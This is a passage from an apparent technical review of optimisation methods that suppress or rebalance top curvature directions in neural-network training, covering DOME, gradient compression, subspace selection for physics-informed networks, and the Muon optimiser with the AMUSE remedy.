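*DOME* (Nicolas, Maouche and colleagues, 2025) removes the top directions altogether, but finds them from the covariance of per-example gradients rather than from the Hessian. Removing 100 directions when training a ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10, or 200 when training a ResNet-18 on the 200-class TinyImageNet, slightly improved both training loss and accuracy. The paper does not report the instability that Zakarin and Singh saw, possibly because its estimate of the directions averages over all of training, so it lags behind the current top subspace and lets through some of the update in that subspace.

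The method helps most when machines compress gradients before sending them. Random compression introduces an error proportional to the gradient's length. On the bowl, the gradient has length about 10, almost entirely from x, so even a small relative error can exceed the 0.1 along y. Removing the x component first makes the error about 100 times smaller. Nicolas and colleagues tested this on MNIST with the gradient compressed a thousandfold. Accuracy was best when they removed about C² directions and fell when they removed many more.

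*A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) chooses eigenvectors by how much of the gradient they carry instead of by eigenvalue. This rule can select bulk directions when the gradient lies there. It doesn't solve the problem of noise, because on the bowl with y = 10 it still selects x until x falls below 0.001.

Muon, an optimiser now used for several large language models, shifts updates towards the bulk without computing any eigenvectors. It replaces each weight matrix's momentum with a matrix whose singular values are all about equal, so a few large components can't dominate the step. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026) found in *AMUSE* that Muon's updates had a much smaller top component than those of SGD or AdamW in a fully connected network trained on 5,000 MNIST digits. But equalising the singular values can magnify a small remaining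 top component and keep the weights oscillating.

Kim and colleagues' remedy is to compute gradients closer and closer to a running average of the weights, where the oscillations partly cancel. The method matched Muon's final performance with 1.51 times fewer steps on a language model with 720 million parameters and 1.34 times fewer on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They computed the Hessian's top eigenvectors only in small networks, where that was practical, so their explanation for the gains at larger scale is an extrapolation.
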